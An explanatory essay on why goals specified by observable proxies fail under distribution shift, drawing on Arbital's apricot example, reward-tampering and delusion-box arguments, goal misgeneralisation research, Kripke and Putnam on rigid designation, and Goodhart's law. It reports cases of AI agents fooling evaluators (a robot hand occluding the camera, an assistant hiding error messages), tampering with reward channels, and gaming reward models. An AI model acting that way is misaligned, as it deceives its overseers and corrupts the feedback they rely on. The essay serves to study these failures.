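# How reliably goals defined by observable descriptions hold when the environment changes

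## What is a goal defined by an observable description?

People usually define a machine's goal by something that the machine, or a person watching it, can measure. A thermostat's goal is to hold a sensor reading steady, a game-playing program's is to raise its score, and a chatbot's is to get approval from the people who rate its answers. But the designers want a warm room, good play and useful answers. The *intended goal* is the state of the world that the designers want. The *description* is the condition on measurable quantities that they use to identify that state, and a *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a machine optimises in place of the intended goal.

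Designers can check that a description fits the intended goal only in the situations available to them. A description picks out whatever satisfies it, so different things may satisfy it when the situations change. A rigid name, by contrast, refers to the same thing in all circumstances. A *distribution shift* is a change in which situations occur, or how often, between the setting where people specified a goal or a system learned it and the setting where the system pursues it.

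### An apricot on a plate

The entry *Environmental goals* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, gives a small example that contains nearly all the parts of the problem. Someone wants one apricot on a plate. The agent, a program that takes in information and chooses actions, receives video from a camera pointed at the room. A human observer presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate, and the agent receives the press as a reward.

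The usual vocabulary for such set-ups comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that separates the state of the world from what an evaluator can see of it, which suits the apricot example. The *state* s covers everything relevant about the room, including whether the plate holds an apricot. When the agent takes action a, the room moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities are the *environment dynamics*. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state. The agent's *policy* π gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

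A state s produces an *observation* o, such as a camera frame, with probability P(o | s), and two different states can produce the same frame. Whether there is an apricot on the plate is therefore a *latent variable*, a quantity that an onlooker has to infer from observations.

The designers want the reward to be 1 exactly when the apricot is there, but the system they built gives a reward of 1 when a press registers. Two links connect the apricot to the reward. The first runs from the state of the plate to what the observer sees, and the second runs from the observer's judgement to the signal the agent receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a notation for the second link. A principal (the person whose goal it is) sees the state s and gives an inner reward ř = u(s), but the agent receives r = d(ř), where the function d itself depends on the state. Normally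 d leaves the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has altered its sensor so that it always reads 1, d returns 1 whatever inner reward the principal gave.

Arbital lists four ways for the set-up to fail. The agent could make fake apricots that fool the observer, which breaks the link between what is on the plate and what the observer sees. It could also seize the button, change how the button connects to the agent's input, or take over the reward channel directly. These three failures break the link between the observer's judgement and the reward signal.

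A simulated robot has already fooled people who were judging it by sight. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the task, and the system worked out a reward function from their choices. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it held its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

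Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that installs software and can discard error messages. If the user takes a clean screen as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. More generally, they prove that if each state yields one fixed observation, this kind of training with unlimited comparisons favours whichever policy *looks* best to the evaluator, given what the evaluator believes about unseen states.

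### How often the description is right

The *reliability* of a description is the share of cases satisfying it in which the intended goal also holds. For the plates, let an automatic detector stand in for the observer and flag every camera image that it classes as an apricot. Reliability is then the number of flagged plates with an apricot divided by the number of all flagged plates. Write b for the share of plates that hold apricots, h for the share of apricots that the detector flags, and f for the share of everything else that it flags. Then

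reliability = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

The numbers in the table are invented. In training, half the plates hold apricots and the rest are empty. Later the agent can also print pictures of apricots, and it prints a great many. The last two rows show one change at a time.

| Situation | Apricots flagged | Other plates flagged | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 495 of 500 | 5 of 500 empty plates | 495/500 = 99% |
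| Later, with printing | 99 of 100 | 855 of 900 pictures | 99/954 ≈ 10% |
| Fewer apricots, no pictures | 99 of 100 | 9 of 900 empty plates | 99/108 ≈ 92% |
| Pictures, as many apricots as before | 495 of 500 | 475 of 500 pictures | 495/970 ≈ 51% |

The detector still flags 99 in 100 apricots and treats empty plates as it did before, so rerunning the original test would give the original results. The mix of plates has changed. Scarcer apricots alone would have caused a drop of 7 percentage points, and the pictures alone a drop of 48. Together they caused a drop of almost 89.

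So it makes little sense to quote a description's reliability without specifying the population of cases. Arbital's *Context disaster* explains the statistical side of this using barrels. Random draws from one barrel support guarantees about further draws from that barrel but not about draws from a different one, though the first barrel may still be informative if the two are alike in the right respects. In the plates example, the agent itself helps to fill the second barrel, since its policy decides how many pictures there are.

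Background knowledge can make up for a poor view. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly, and reasoned perfectly about the environment, would give correct feedback on average even without looking. Similarly, an observer who knew that nine plates in ten now carried pictures would give a flag very little weight. Lang and colleagues call the case of the perfectly informed evaluator unrealistic, which seems right, since someone who knew the policy that well would have little need for the button.

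Apricots that the detector misses do not lower this measure of reliability. A detector would therefore be perfectly reliable, but useless, if it flagged only one real apricot a year.

### Where new cases come from

**The environment changes by itself.** *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its user, Alice, always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. When the pandemic arrives, Alice prefers video calls, but the scheduler keeps booking restaurants. The absence of a pandemic never varied during training, so nothing in the data marked it as important. The scheduler learned its goal from examples, but a hand-written rule about restaurants would have failed too. In the kitchen example, the equivalent might be a grocer starting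 to stock small peaches.

**The agent's own optimisation leads it to unusual cases.** Suppose that the 5 empty plates out of 500 that the detector flagged in training each had a round orange stain. An agent that moved plates about at random would occasionally produce such a plate, and the error would stay at 1%. An agent that is rewarded for each flag, and can stain a plate faster than it can fetch fruit, will produce almost nothing but stained, empty plates, even though the room and the list of possible actions have not changed.

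An agent can also change its environment without exploiting any error. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a simple grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters. The agents could also pick up shields, and a monster that ran into a shielded agent disappeared along with the shield. Some agents were trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, those agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. By destroying the monsters, they had created an environment they had rarely encountered in training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the same loop as *performativity* and gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users do, and so change the data it learns from next.

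**The agent gains new actions.** The printer is an example of this. The Arbital entry sketches a toy model of the general case, which it describes as untested. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when the apricot is on the plate. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range in which the variables from Eₘ₊₁ upwards stay at zero. While those variables are zero, the reward equals E₁. When the range widens, they start to change, and for some of their values the agent receives a reward even though E₁ is 0. If those rewards are easier to get, ordinary training would probably lead the agent to pursue them.

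This can happen even if the rule for scoring outcomes stays the same. In Arbital's version, the system maximises U, V measures what people value, and V = 0 is the outcome of never running the system. Among the policies available at first, the one with the highest expected U has an expected V above zero. Among a larger set of policies, the one with the highest expected U has an expected V below zero. The entry's example is an AI that maximises smiles. While it can do little, it produces smiles by doing its job well. With more options, it could give people heroin or stretch their mouths with steel fingers.

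The extreme case is an action that changes the agent's own input. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports an argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that rewrites observations before they reach the agent. Suppose the agent gives probability P to the existence of a box that would yield a constant reward of 1, and expects an average reward r, less than 1, without using it. Reaching for the box is then worth at least P and leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so a reward-maximising agent will choose the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), or 2/3 when r = 0.5.

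**The concepts in the description stop fitting.** Suppose a grower crosses apricots with plums, or a laboratory grows apricot flesh without a tree. Until somebody decides whether "apricot" covers these, the number of apricots in the kitchen is unsettled, and so is the numerator of the reliability fraction. Peaches, stains and pictures don't cause this problem, because a careful person could still count the real apricots.

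A description can be loose in this way from the start. *Locality of goals*, a forum post on how far from a system one must look to check whether it has met its goal, discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remarks on the thermostat. Dennett observes that a thermostat has no concept of heat, and that the same mechanism with other attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The word "temperature" comes from the people describing it. He thinks a device with richer senses and more ability to reason would fit fewer environments, and it would make more sense to say that its goal concerned the particular room it was in. A commenter on the post doubts that goals about the environment are a separate kind, since any system can consult only its inputs, internal state and outputs. That seems right about what an agent can *check*, but it doesn't affect reliability, because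 whether a flagged plate holds an apricot does not depend on whether the agent can tell.

These sources combine. The 900 pictures needed both a printer and a reward that made printing worthwhile.

### Faults in the specification and faults in the learning

An agent may do the wrong thing because its instructions were wrong or because it learned the wrong lesson from correct ones. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (what they actually use to build the system) and the revealed objective (what best describes the system's behaviour). *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses almost the same three levels. In *reward misspecification*, the design objective differs from the ideal one because the reward function ranks some outcomes differently from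 the intended goal. If the system's behaviour reveals an objective other than the design objective, the fault is in the learning. One such fault is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

A footnote in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for telling misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. A misbehaving agent scores high on the reward function under misspecification and low under goal misgeneralisation. The printing agent collects a reward for most of its pictures, so the specification is at fault. A second agent has been trained with the apricots always in a blue bowl. Someone moves them to a red bowl and puts lemons in the blue one. The agent delivers a lemon, and the observer does not press the button. The reward function ranked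 lemon and apricot correctly, but training never included a case that separated "bring an apricot" from "bring what is in the blue bowl".

Many learning faults involve no new goal. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. Maier and colleagues divide a trained model's shortfall into approximation error (the model cannot represent the best rule), estimation error (the training cases are only a sample of the real ones) and optimisation error (training stops before finding the best available rule). Estimation error matters most for the blue bowl, because it changes the objective that training works on. Maier and colleagues argue that all three errors are above zero in practice, so a trained model almost surely misses its objective. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how large the miss is or whether it amounts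 to a different goal.

The test is less clear when the agent tampers with the reward channel. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that tampering can count as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, whereas Arbital traces it to a goal defined over the agent's input, which sounds like misspecification. The disagreement is probably about which number to call the reward. An agent that has rewired its sensor scores high on the signal r it receives and low on the inner reward ř the principal would give. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also points out that misgeneralisation and misspecification can occur in the same system.

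The two faults need different repairs. More practice under the same reward only makes the printing agent better at printing. Rewriting the reward doesn't help the agent with the blue bowl, because its reward was already right. To tell the faults apart, we have to know what the training feedback favoured, and sometimes nobody does. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that still gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative even when the answer could do harm. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

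## How does describing a thing differ from naming it rigidly?

In the apricot example, "whatever the detector flags" picked out apricots during training and mostly pictures later, while "apricot" referred to apricots throughout. Philosophers of language have long argued about this difference between descriptions and names, starting with proper names. "Aristotle" refers to a man who died more than two thousand years ago. Nobody can point at him, so it isn't obvious what connects the name to the man.

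### Names as shortened descriptions

Around 1900, Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell independently developed *descriptivism*, the view that a name is short for a description and refers to whoever fits it. If "Aristotle" is short for "the last great philosopher of antiquity", then "Aristotle was fond of dogs" means that antiquity had exactly one last great philosopher and that he was fond of dogs.

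Saul Kripke made the best-known attack on this view in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. He began with the view's strengths. It explains how we can talk about Napoleon without having met him, because we know that he was emperor of the French and lost at Waterloo, and only one man fits that description. It explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could be a discovery. People used "Hesperus" for a bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" for one in the morning sky, and both turned out to be Venus. It also makes sense of the question of whether Aristotle existed, which becomes the question of whether anybody fitted the description.

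### Three arguments against descriptivism

Kripke's *modal* argument concerns what might have happened. Philosophers discuss this in terms of possible worlds, which Kripke explains with a pair of dice. The dice can land in 36 ways, one that actually happens and 35 that could have happened instead. Similarly, a possible world is a complete way that everything might have gone.

Richard Nixon won the US presidential election of 1968, but Hubert Humphrey might have won it. So "the winner of the 1968 election" picks out Nixon in our world and Humphrey in some others. Nobody except Nixon could have been Nixon, and when we imagine a world in which he lost, we are still talking about him. The name therefore can't be short for the description. Kripke called such a name a *rigid designator*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines as an expression that designates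 the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never designates anything else. The definition concerns how we use the word, so we can still call him "Nixon" when we describe a world in which his parents gave him another name.

Some descriptions are rigid too. "The successor of 2" picks out the number 3 in every possible world, because no other number could fit. Kripke calls this *de facto* rigidity. A name is rigid *de jure*, because we use it for a particular object whatever else is true of that object.

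A descriptivist can reply that "the winner might have lost" is also true if we take it to be about the man who in fact won, and that names may be descriptions we always read this way. Kripke answered that names and descriptions differ even in sentences without a "might". A painting of the situation described by "Aristotle was fond of dogs" has to depict Aristotle, not some other man with dogs who has every property we use to identify Aristotle.

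The *epistemic* argument is about what a speaker can know without investigation. If "Jonah" meant "the prophet who was inside a big fish and preached at Nineveh", anyone who understood the name would know that Jonah, if he existed, did those things. But biblical scholars generally hold that Jonah was a real prophet and that the stories about him are legends. They could be mistaken, but their view is not contradictory, as it would be if the name meant that description.

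For the *semantic* argument, Kripke supposes that a speaker's only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, but that an unknown man, Schmidt, did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the descriptivist view, this speaker uses "Gödel" to refer to Schmidt. Kripke thinks the name plainly refers to Gödel, about whom the speaker has a false belief. In a more realistic case, many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, which Kripke had heard were really Richard Dedekind's. If so, those people have a false belief about Peano, rather than a true belief about Dedekind.

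Kripke replaces the description with a chain of communication. Parents name a baby, friends pick up the name, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman, because the name reached them through a chain that goes back to him. Kripke did not claim this was a complete theory. A chain also connects "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to the saint.

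These arguments rely on judgements about what speakers would say, and speakers may differ. *What Kripke Should have Said* (Stanley, 2008) discusses work by Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich, who argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in the story to refer to Schmidt. If they are right, the semantic argument does not hold for every community. The modal argument would be unaffected, since it doesn't use the Gödel story.

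### Water on another planet

Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued for a similar view of words for substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can distinguish XYZ from water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam holds that it isn't water, and that visitors from Earth would say so once they had analysed it.

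In Putnam's thought experiment, no one on Earth or Twin Earth in 1750 could have done the analysis that distinguishes H₂O from XYZ. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts, feelings and beliefs about what each calls "water", but Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. Putnam concludes that "meanings" are not in the head, which also bears on the dispute over whether a language model's words refer to anything.

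On Putnam's account, a sample and a relation of sameness settle what "water" refers to. When Oscar points at a glass and calls its contents water, he means whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around him call "water". Two samples are the same liquid if they share the important physical properties, and finding out whether they do may take a great deal of research. Putnam therefore treats an ordinary test for water, such as being clear and drinkable, as a way of pointing out a standard, not as a definition. *Naming and Necessity* makes a similar point in its third lecture. Iron pyrites has many of the marks by which people first identified gold, but it was never gold, and people did not have to change the meaning of "gold" to exclude it.

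Not every speaker needs to be able to apply the standard. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because he relies on others in his community who can tell the trees apart.

### Fixing a referent without giving a meaning

Kripke distinguishes a description that gives a term's meaning from one that only fixes its referent. Suppose someone defines one metre as the length of a stick S at time t₀. If the definition gave the meaning of "one metre", S could not have been any other length at t₀. But S would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. The definition uses S only to pick out a particular length. "One metre" then refers to that length in every possible world, whereas "the length of S at t₀" refers to different lengths in different worlds.

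Someone who uses the length of stick S at time t₀ to fix what "one metre" refers to knows, without measuring anything, that S was one metre long at t₀, even though S could have had a different length then. The same is true of Neptune, if the astronomer Leverrier named it before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. He could be sure that Neptune, if it existed, caused those irregularities, and still consistently believe that it would not have caused them if something had knocked it off course a million years earlier.

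The word "actual" can make a description rigid. In a world where Humphrey won the 1968 election, "the winner of the 1968 election" refers to Humphrey, but "the *actual* winner of the 1968 election" still refers to Nixon, because "actual" means the person who won in our world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses α as a name for the actual world and supposes that "Petrarch" is short for "the famous humanist most closely associated, in α, with the Italian Renaissance". That phrase refers to Petrarch whatever happens to the Renaissance in other worlds. The philosopher David Kaplan proposed an operator, "Dthat", that makes any description rigid.

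### How descriptivists reply

One reply is to replace the single description with a cluster of them. On a *cluster theory*, such as John Searle's, a speaker associates many properties with a name, and the name refers to whatever has enough of them. Kripke compares this to a vote in which some properties may count for more than others. The theory still works well when one or two of the speaker's beliefs are false. But Aristotle might have done none of the things for which we remember him, so the cluster is no more necessary to him than any single property in it. A speaker's whole cluster may also fit the wrong man, as it would in the Gödel story.

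*Causal descriptivism* turns Kripke's own picture of reference into a description. Perhaps "Gödel" is short for something like "the person at the start of the chain that brought this name to me". Peter Strawson had already suggested that one speaker can borrow a reference from another. Kripke objected that speakers forget or misremember their sources. Suppose you heard "Cicero" from Smith, who was talking about the Roman orator, but think you heard it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. You still refer to the orator. A description that mentions the real chain rather than the remembered one avoids this problem. Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke that any statement of the conditions for reference that doesn't use the notion of reference will itself give a description that the referent satisfies. Kripke doubted that such a statement exists, but replied that if it does, the description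 will be completely different from the ones that Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind. That seems fair, and it leaves causal descriptivism as a possible theory, though one that takes most of its content from Kripke. The description would also need the word "actual", since a different person might have been at the start of the chain.

*Two-dimensional semantics* lets a descriptivist accept rigidity outright. We evaluate an expression in two steps. First we choose which world to take as actual, that is, the one where the speakers live and use their words. Then we choose which world to talk about. The table shows this for two phrases and two worlds, one where H₂O fills the lakes and one where XYZ does.

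| Phrase | World taken as actual | Referent when we evaluate the H₂O world | Referent when we evaluate the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|---|
| the clear drinkable liquid around here | H₂O world | H₂O | XYZ |
| the clear drinkable liquid around here | XYZ world | H₂O | XYZ |
| the *actual* clear drinkable liquid around here | H₂O world | H₂O | H₂O |
| the *actual* clear drinkable liquid around here | XYZ world | XYZ | XYZ |

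What a plain description picks out depends only on the world we are evaluating, but adding "actual" makes it depend only on the world taken as actual. Putnam considers both patterns for "water". He rejects the theory that a liquid in a world W is water if it is the same liquid as the sample *in W*, and accepts the theory that it is water if it is the same liquid as the sample *in the actual world*.

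The two phrases pick out the same liquid whenever the world we evaluate is the one we took as actual. Even in 1750, without any chemistry, Oscar can know that water is the clear drinkable liquid in whichever world turns out to be his. Two-dimensional descriptivists treat that knowledge as the descriptive part of the meaning of "water". This explains how people could discover that water is H₂O even though, given that our lakes hold H₂O, water could not have been anything else.

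So the modal argument no longer counts against descriptivism, but the Gödel story still does. If Schmidt actually proved arithmetic incomplete, then "the man who proved arithmetic incomplete" picks out Schmidt, even though the name "Gödel" still refers to Gödel. The descriptivist needs a better description, and the obvious candidate is one that identifies Gödel by the causal history of his name.

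### Fred, who seeks food or red things

The same contrast arises for goals. Suppose a forager, Fred, lives where all food is red and everything red is food. He might sort what he finds by whether it would nourish him or by whether it is red. Both methods give the same results there. But in a place where the food is blue, he will pass it by if he sorts by colour.

An observer who sees only Fred's behaviour at home can't tell whether he is tracking colour, nourishment or something else. Suppose she dyes the food blue. If Fred keeps chasing red things, he was not tracking nourishment. If he goes straight to the blue food, he was not tracking colour, but he may be following a smell, so she would have to vary that next. She can rule out hypotheses this way, but she can never confirm that he is tracking nourishment itself, because there is always some variation she hasn't tried.

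If food is the intended goal, redness is a proxy, and "the red things" is a non-rigid description of food. It picks out food at home and something else abroad. A possible remedy is to give Fred a goal that refers to food rigidly, the way "water" refers to H₂O, so that the food's colour no longer matters.

Whether a goal is good doesn't depend on whether the words for it are rigid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers sometimes count "redness" as a rigid term. If Fred wants red things, he wants the same property in every world, just as he would if he wanted food, but it's the wrong property because food isn't red everywhere. The phrase "things of whatever colour the food is around here" is non-rigid, since it picks out red things at home and blue things abroad, yet it would lead Fred to food in both places.

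A rigid goal can even be worse. Suppose that we fix "food" by a sample, so that it means the same species of berry that Fred ate at home. On an island with no such berries and plenty of nuts, this Fred starves. Similarly, a thirsty traveller on Twin Earth has no reason to insist on H₂O if XYZ is safe to drink. Putnam (1982), in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, allows for differences of purpose like this. When he translates what someone on Twin Earth says about a glass of "water", he writes, he may or may not add a footnote to say that the liquid is XYZ, depending on why he is translating. Designers have to decide whether they want a particular thing or anything that does the same job. (Wishes raise a similar choice, between the thing that someone now wants, the *de re* reading, and whatever she comes to want, the *de dicto* reading.)

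An agent acting in a new environment also has to identify things that we can simply stipulate when we talk about a possible world. Kripke says possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes". When we say "suppose Nixon had lost", we don't have to search that world for Nixon. But when Fred arrives somewhere new, he has to work out from colours and smells which things are food. A rigid term determines whether he has *found* food, but it doesn't help him recognise it. Similarly, a prospector who brought home pyrites thinking it was gold was already using the word "gold" with the right referent.

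### When training fixes the wrong referent

In the table's terms, the training setting corresponds to the world taken as actual, and each new environment corresponds to a world to evaluate. Strictly, a new environment is usually a later time or another place in our own world, but Putnam applies the same test of sameness to those. A rigid goal keeps the same referent across environments, and the training setting alone determines that referent.

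Suppose an engineer builds a robot to fetch the same liquid as the one in a certain jar. She believes the jar holds water, but it holds gin. If she describes the goal as "the liquid *actually* in the jar", the robot will fetch gin everywhere, however the environment changes, so the description preserves her mistake.

Putnam considers a very similar case, in which he points at a glass of gin by mistake and says that this liquid is called water. He doesn't intend the definition to stand, because it presupposed that the glass held a normal sample of water. When that presupposition fails, other conditions apply instead. A speaker can withdraw the definition because she was trying to name something other than whatever was in the glass. The robot has only the jar to go by, unless the engineer gives it another criterion.

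Heidi Savage argues in *Descriptive Names and Shifty Characters* that people keep using the description that introduced a name long after the name is in use. "Jack the Ripper" began as a name for whoever had committed certain murders. If the police jail an innocent man and everybody calls him Jack the Ripper, people will take the name away from him when the truth comes out and give it to the real murderer. Savage thinks the name's referent has then shifted. A guard who said earlier that Jack was very polite was talking about the prisoner, so we wouldn't judge his remark false even if the murderer was rude. She concludes that the description must do more than fix the referent once, at the start.

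A defender of Kripke could say that the guard misapplied a name that had always belonged to the murderer. Kripke describes two people who see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and say that Jones is raking the leaves. In a sense they refer to Smith, but "Jones" is still Jones's name. That seems a good answer to the example of the guard, but on either account, people could correct the mistake only because they still had the description and could check it against new evidence. The same description, together with bad evidence, had attached the name to an innocent man. If a designer keeps a goal open to correction by its description, the goal can also be redirected to anything that merely seems to fit the description. Fixing the referent permanently prevents this, but then an error made at the start can't be corrected.

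### Which kind does a sample fix?

Suppose now that the jar does hold water. A sample belongs to many kinds at once, and this one is also a liquid, a drink and a colourless substance. When somebody names a kind by pointing at the sample, something has to determine which of these kinds they are naming. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the question is which kind the sample is being pointed to as a member of.

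In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of naming ceremonies, the words that accompany a pointing gesture help determine what the new term names. Someone who points at an object can name the object itself or the substance it is a sample of. She can also point at an old artefact to name its ceremonial function, or at a wolf pack to name its leader.

A footnote in *Naming and Necessity* discusses Peter Geach's argument that a name's meaning includes a sorting word, such as "man". Geach held that pointing is always ambiguous, so a person who names Nixon by pointing has to mean "that *man*". Otherwise the name might belong to Nixon's nose, or to a brief stage of his life. Kripke replies that the sorting word may turn out to be false of the thing named. Dobbin might prove not to be a horse, and if Lot had named his guests as men, they would still have been angels. Kripke also points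 out that most speakers learn a name from others and never witness the pointing. These are good reasons to keep the sorting word out of the name's later meaning, but they don't show that the person who first points can do without one. Some rough description therefore seems necessary when the referent is fixed.

Fred's case shows how many candidate goals a sample can leave. Suppose that everything he meets at home is either nourishing, red, round and grown on a bush, or none of these. Any one of the four features, or any combination joined by "and", then sorts everything there correctly. That leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible goals, and only new kinds of sample can eliminate any of them. If a teacher who knows what nourishes Fred accepts a round blue berry from a bush, the 8 goals that require redness drop out and 7 remain. If she rejects a round, bush-grown berry that would not nourish him, 3 more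 go. If she then accepts a nourishing root, which is neither round nor from a bush, only "nourishing" is left. These three cases single out the goal, which rigidity could not do, but they suffice only because the list of features was short and complete, which it never is outside an invented example. The agent that learned to bring whatever was in the blue bowl had never met even one case that separated its candidate goals.

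Kripke and Putnam could rely largely on nature to determine what a term refers to. Samples of water share a chemical structure, so what counted as "the same liquid as this" was fairly definite even before anyone knew that structure. Whether a term picks out a single kind still depends on the facts, and *Naming and Necessity* allows that the animals we call tigers might have turned out to be two unrelated kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is more controversial to claim that terms for more artificial properties, such as "bachelorhood" or "soda pop", are rigid. Many of the goals that people give to machines, such as a tidy room or a helpful answer, are more like soda pop than water. A hundred sample answers may all be accurate, polite, confident and pleasing to the person who rated them, and no scientific analysis of the answers can show which of those properties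 the designers meant.

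## Why does optimising a measure break its link to the goal?

The agent that stained empty plates so that the detector would flag them as apricots caused its own distribution shift. Optimising any imperfect proxy can cause such a shift.

A policy π determines how often each combination of state s and action a occurs. These frequencies, written μ_π(s, a), are the policy's *occupancy*, and the policy's average reward is the sum of μ_π(s, a)R(s, a) over all combinations. Designers compare a proxy with the intended goal on cases that an earlier policy produced. Training then adjusts the policy towards the occupancy with the highest average proxy reward. This makes cases that meet the goal well more frequent, but also cases where the proxy reward is too high.

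This failure is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. In its model, a regulator cannot observe the goal G and instead accepts only the cases where a metric M reaches some threshold.

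In *regressional* Goodhart, M equals G plus noise. Cases with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have positive noise, so G is usually lower than M. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. Any inexact measure has this problem. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form because someone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it.

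In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the measure's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. This can happen when someone has fitted a straight line to a curve that is nearly straight over the observed range, or when the relationship itself changes at some point, as when an instrument under-reads wind speeds above those it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says the extremal form is harder to anticipate.

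*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. For example, a teacher who alters test scores changes the metric but not what the pupils have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant's other example is a developer who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind and make the model wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an example involving *reward models*, which are systems trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Informative answers are often both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A language model trained against it then writes longer answers that are no better.

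*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. An agent may also learn which metric the regulator will use and arrange for the high-scoring cases to be ones that suit its own goals.

These forms often occur together. The agent that printed pictures of apricots is a causal case, because it raised the number of flags without bringing fruit. It may also be an adversarial case, depending on whether a trained agent has goals apart from its reward.

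### How much of a gain is real?

Let U be the proxy, V the true value and X the error, so that U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If we learn only that U = u, nothing distinguishes V from X, so each has an expected value of u/2. Half of any gain in the proxy is real. With unequal variances, the real share is

σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_X),

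so an error with nine times the variance of the true value leaves a tenth of the gain. But that share stays the same however high u goes, which means that harder selection on the proxy always yields more true value.

This depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as its size. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution. The table gives the average true value among cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold. In both columns, the true value is normal with variance 1, and the error has mean 0 and variance 1. In the last column, the error's density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so the probability of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³.

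| Proxy above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

Mild selection works equally well with either error. Under stronger selection, the values in the heavy-tailed column fall back towards 0, the average without selection. A true value above 10 occurs less than once in 10²³ cases, whereas the heavy-tailed error exceeds 10 about once in 5,000. Nearly every case with a proxy above 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a very large error.

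Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then selecting ever more strictly on the proxy returns the average true value to its level before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly distinguishes a weak law, for normally distributed errors, from a strong law, under which the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the cases with the highest proxy values.

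Developers who train language models on human feedback usually try to limit such damage by penalising departures from the original model. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which measures how much a distribution P differs from a distribution Q. Training then maximises E[U] − βD, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

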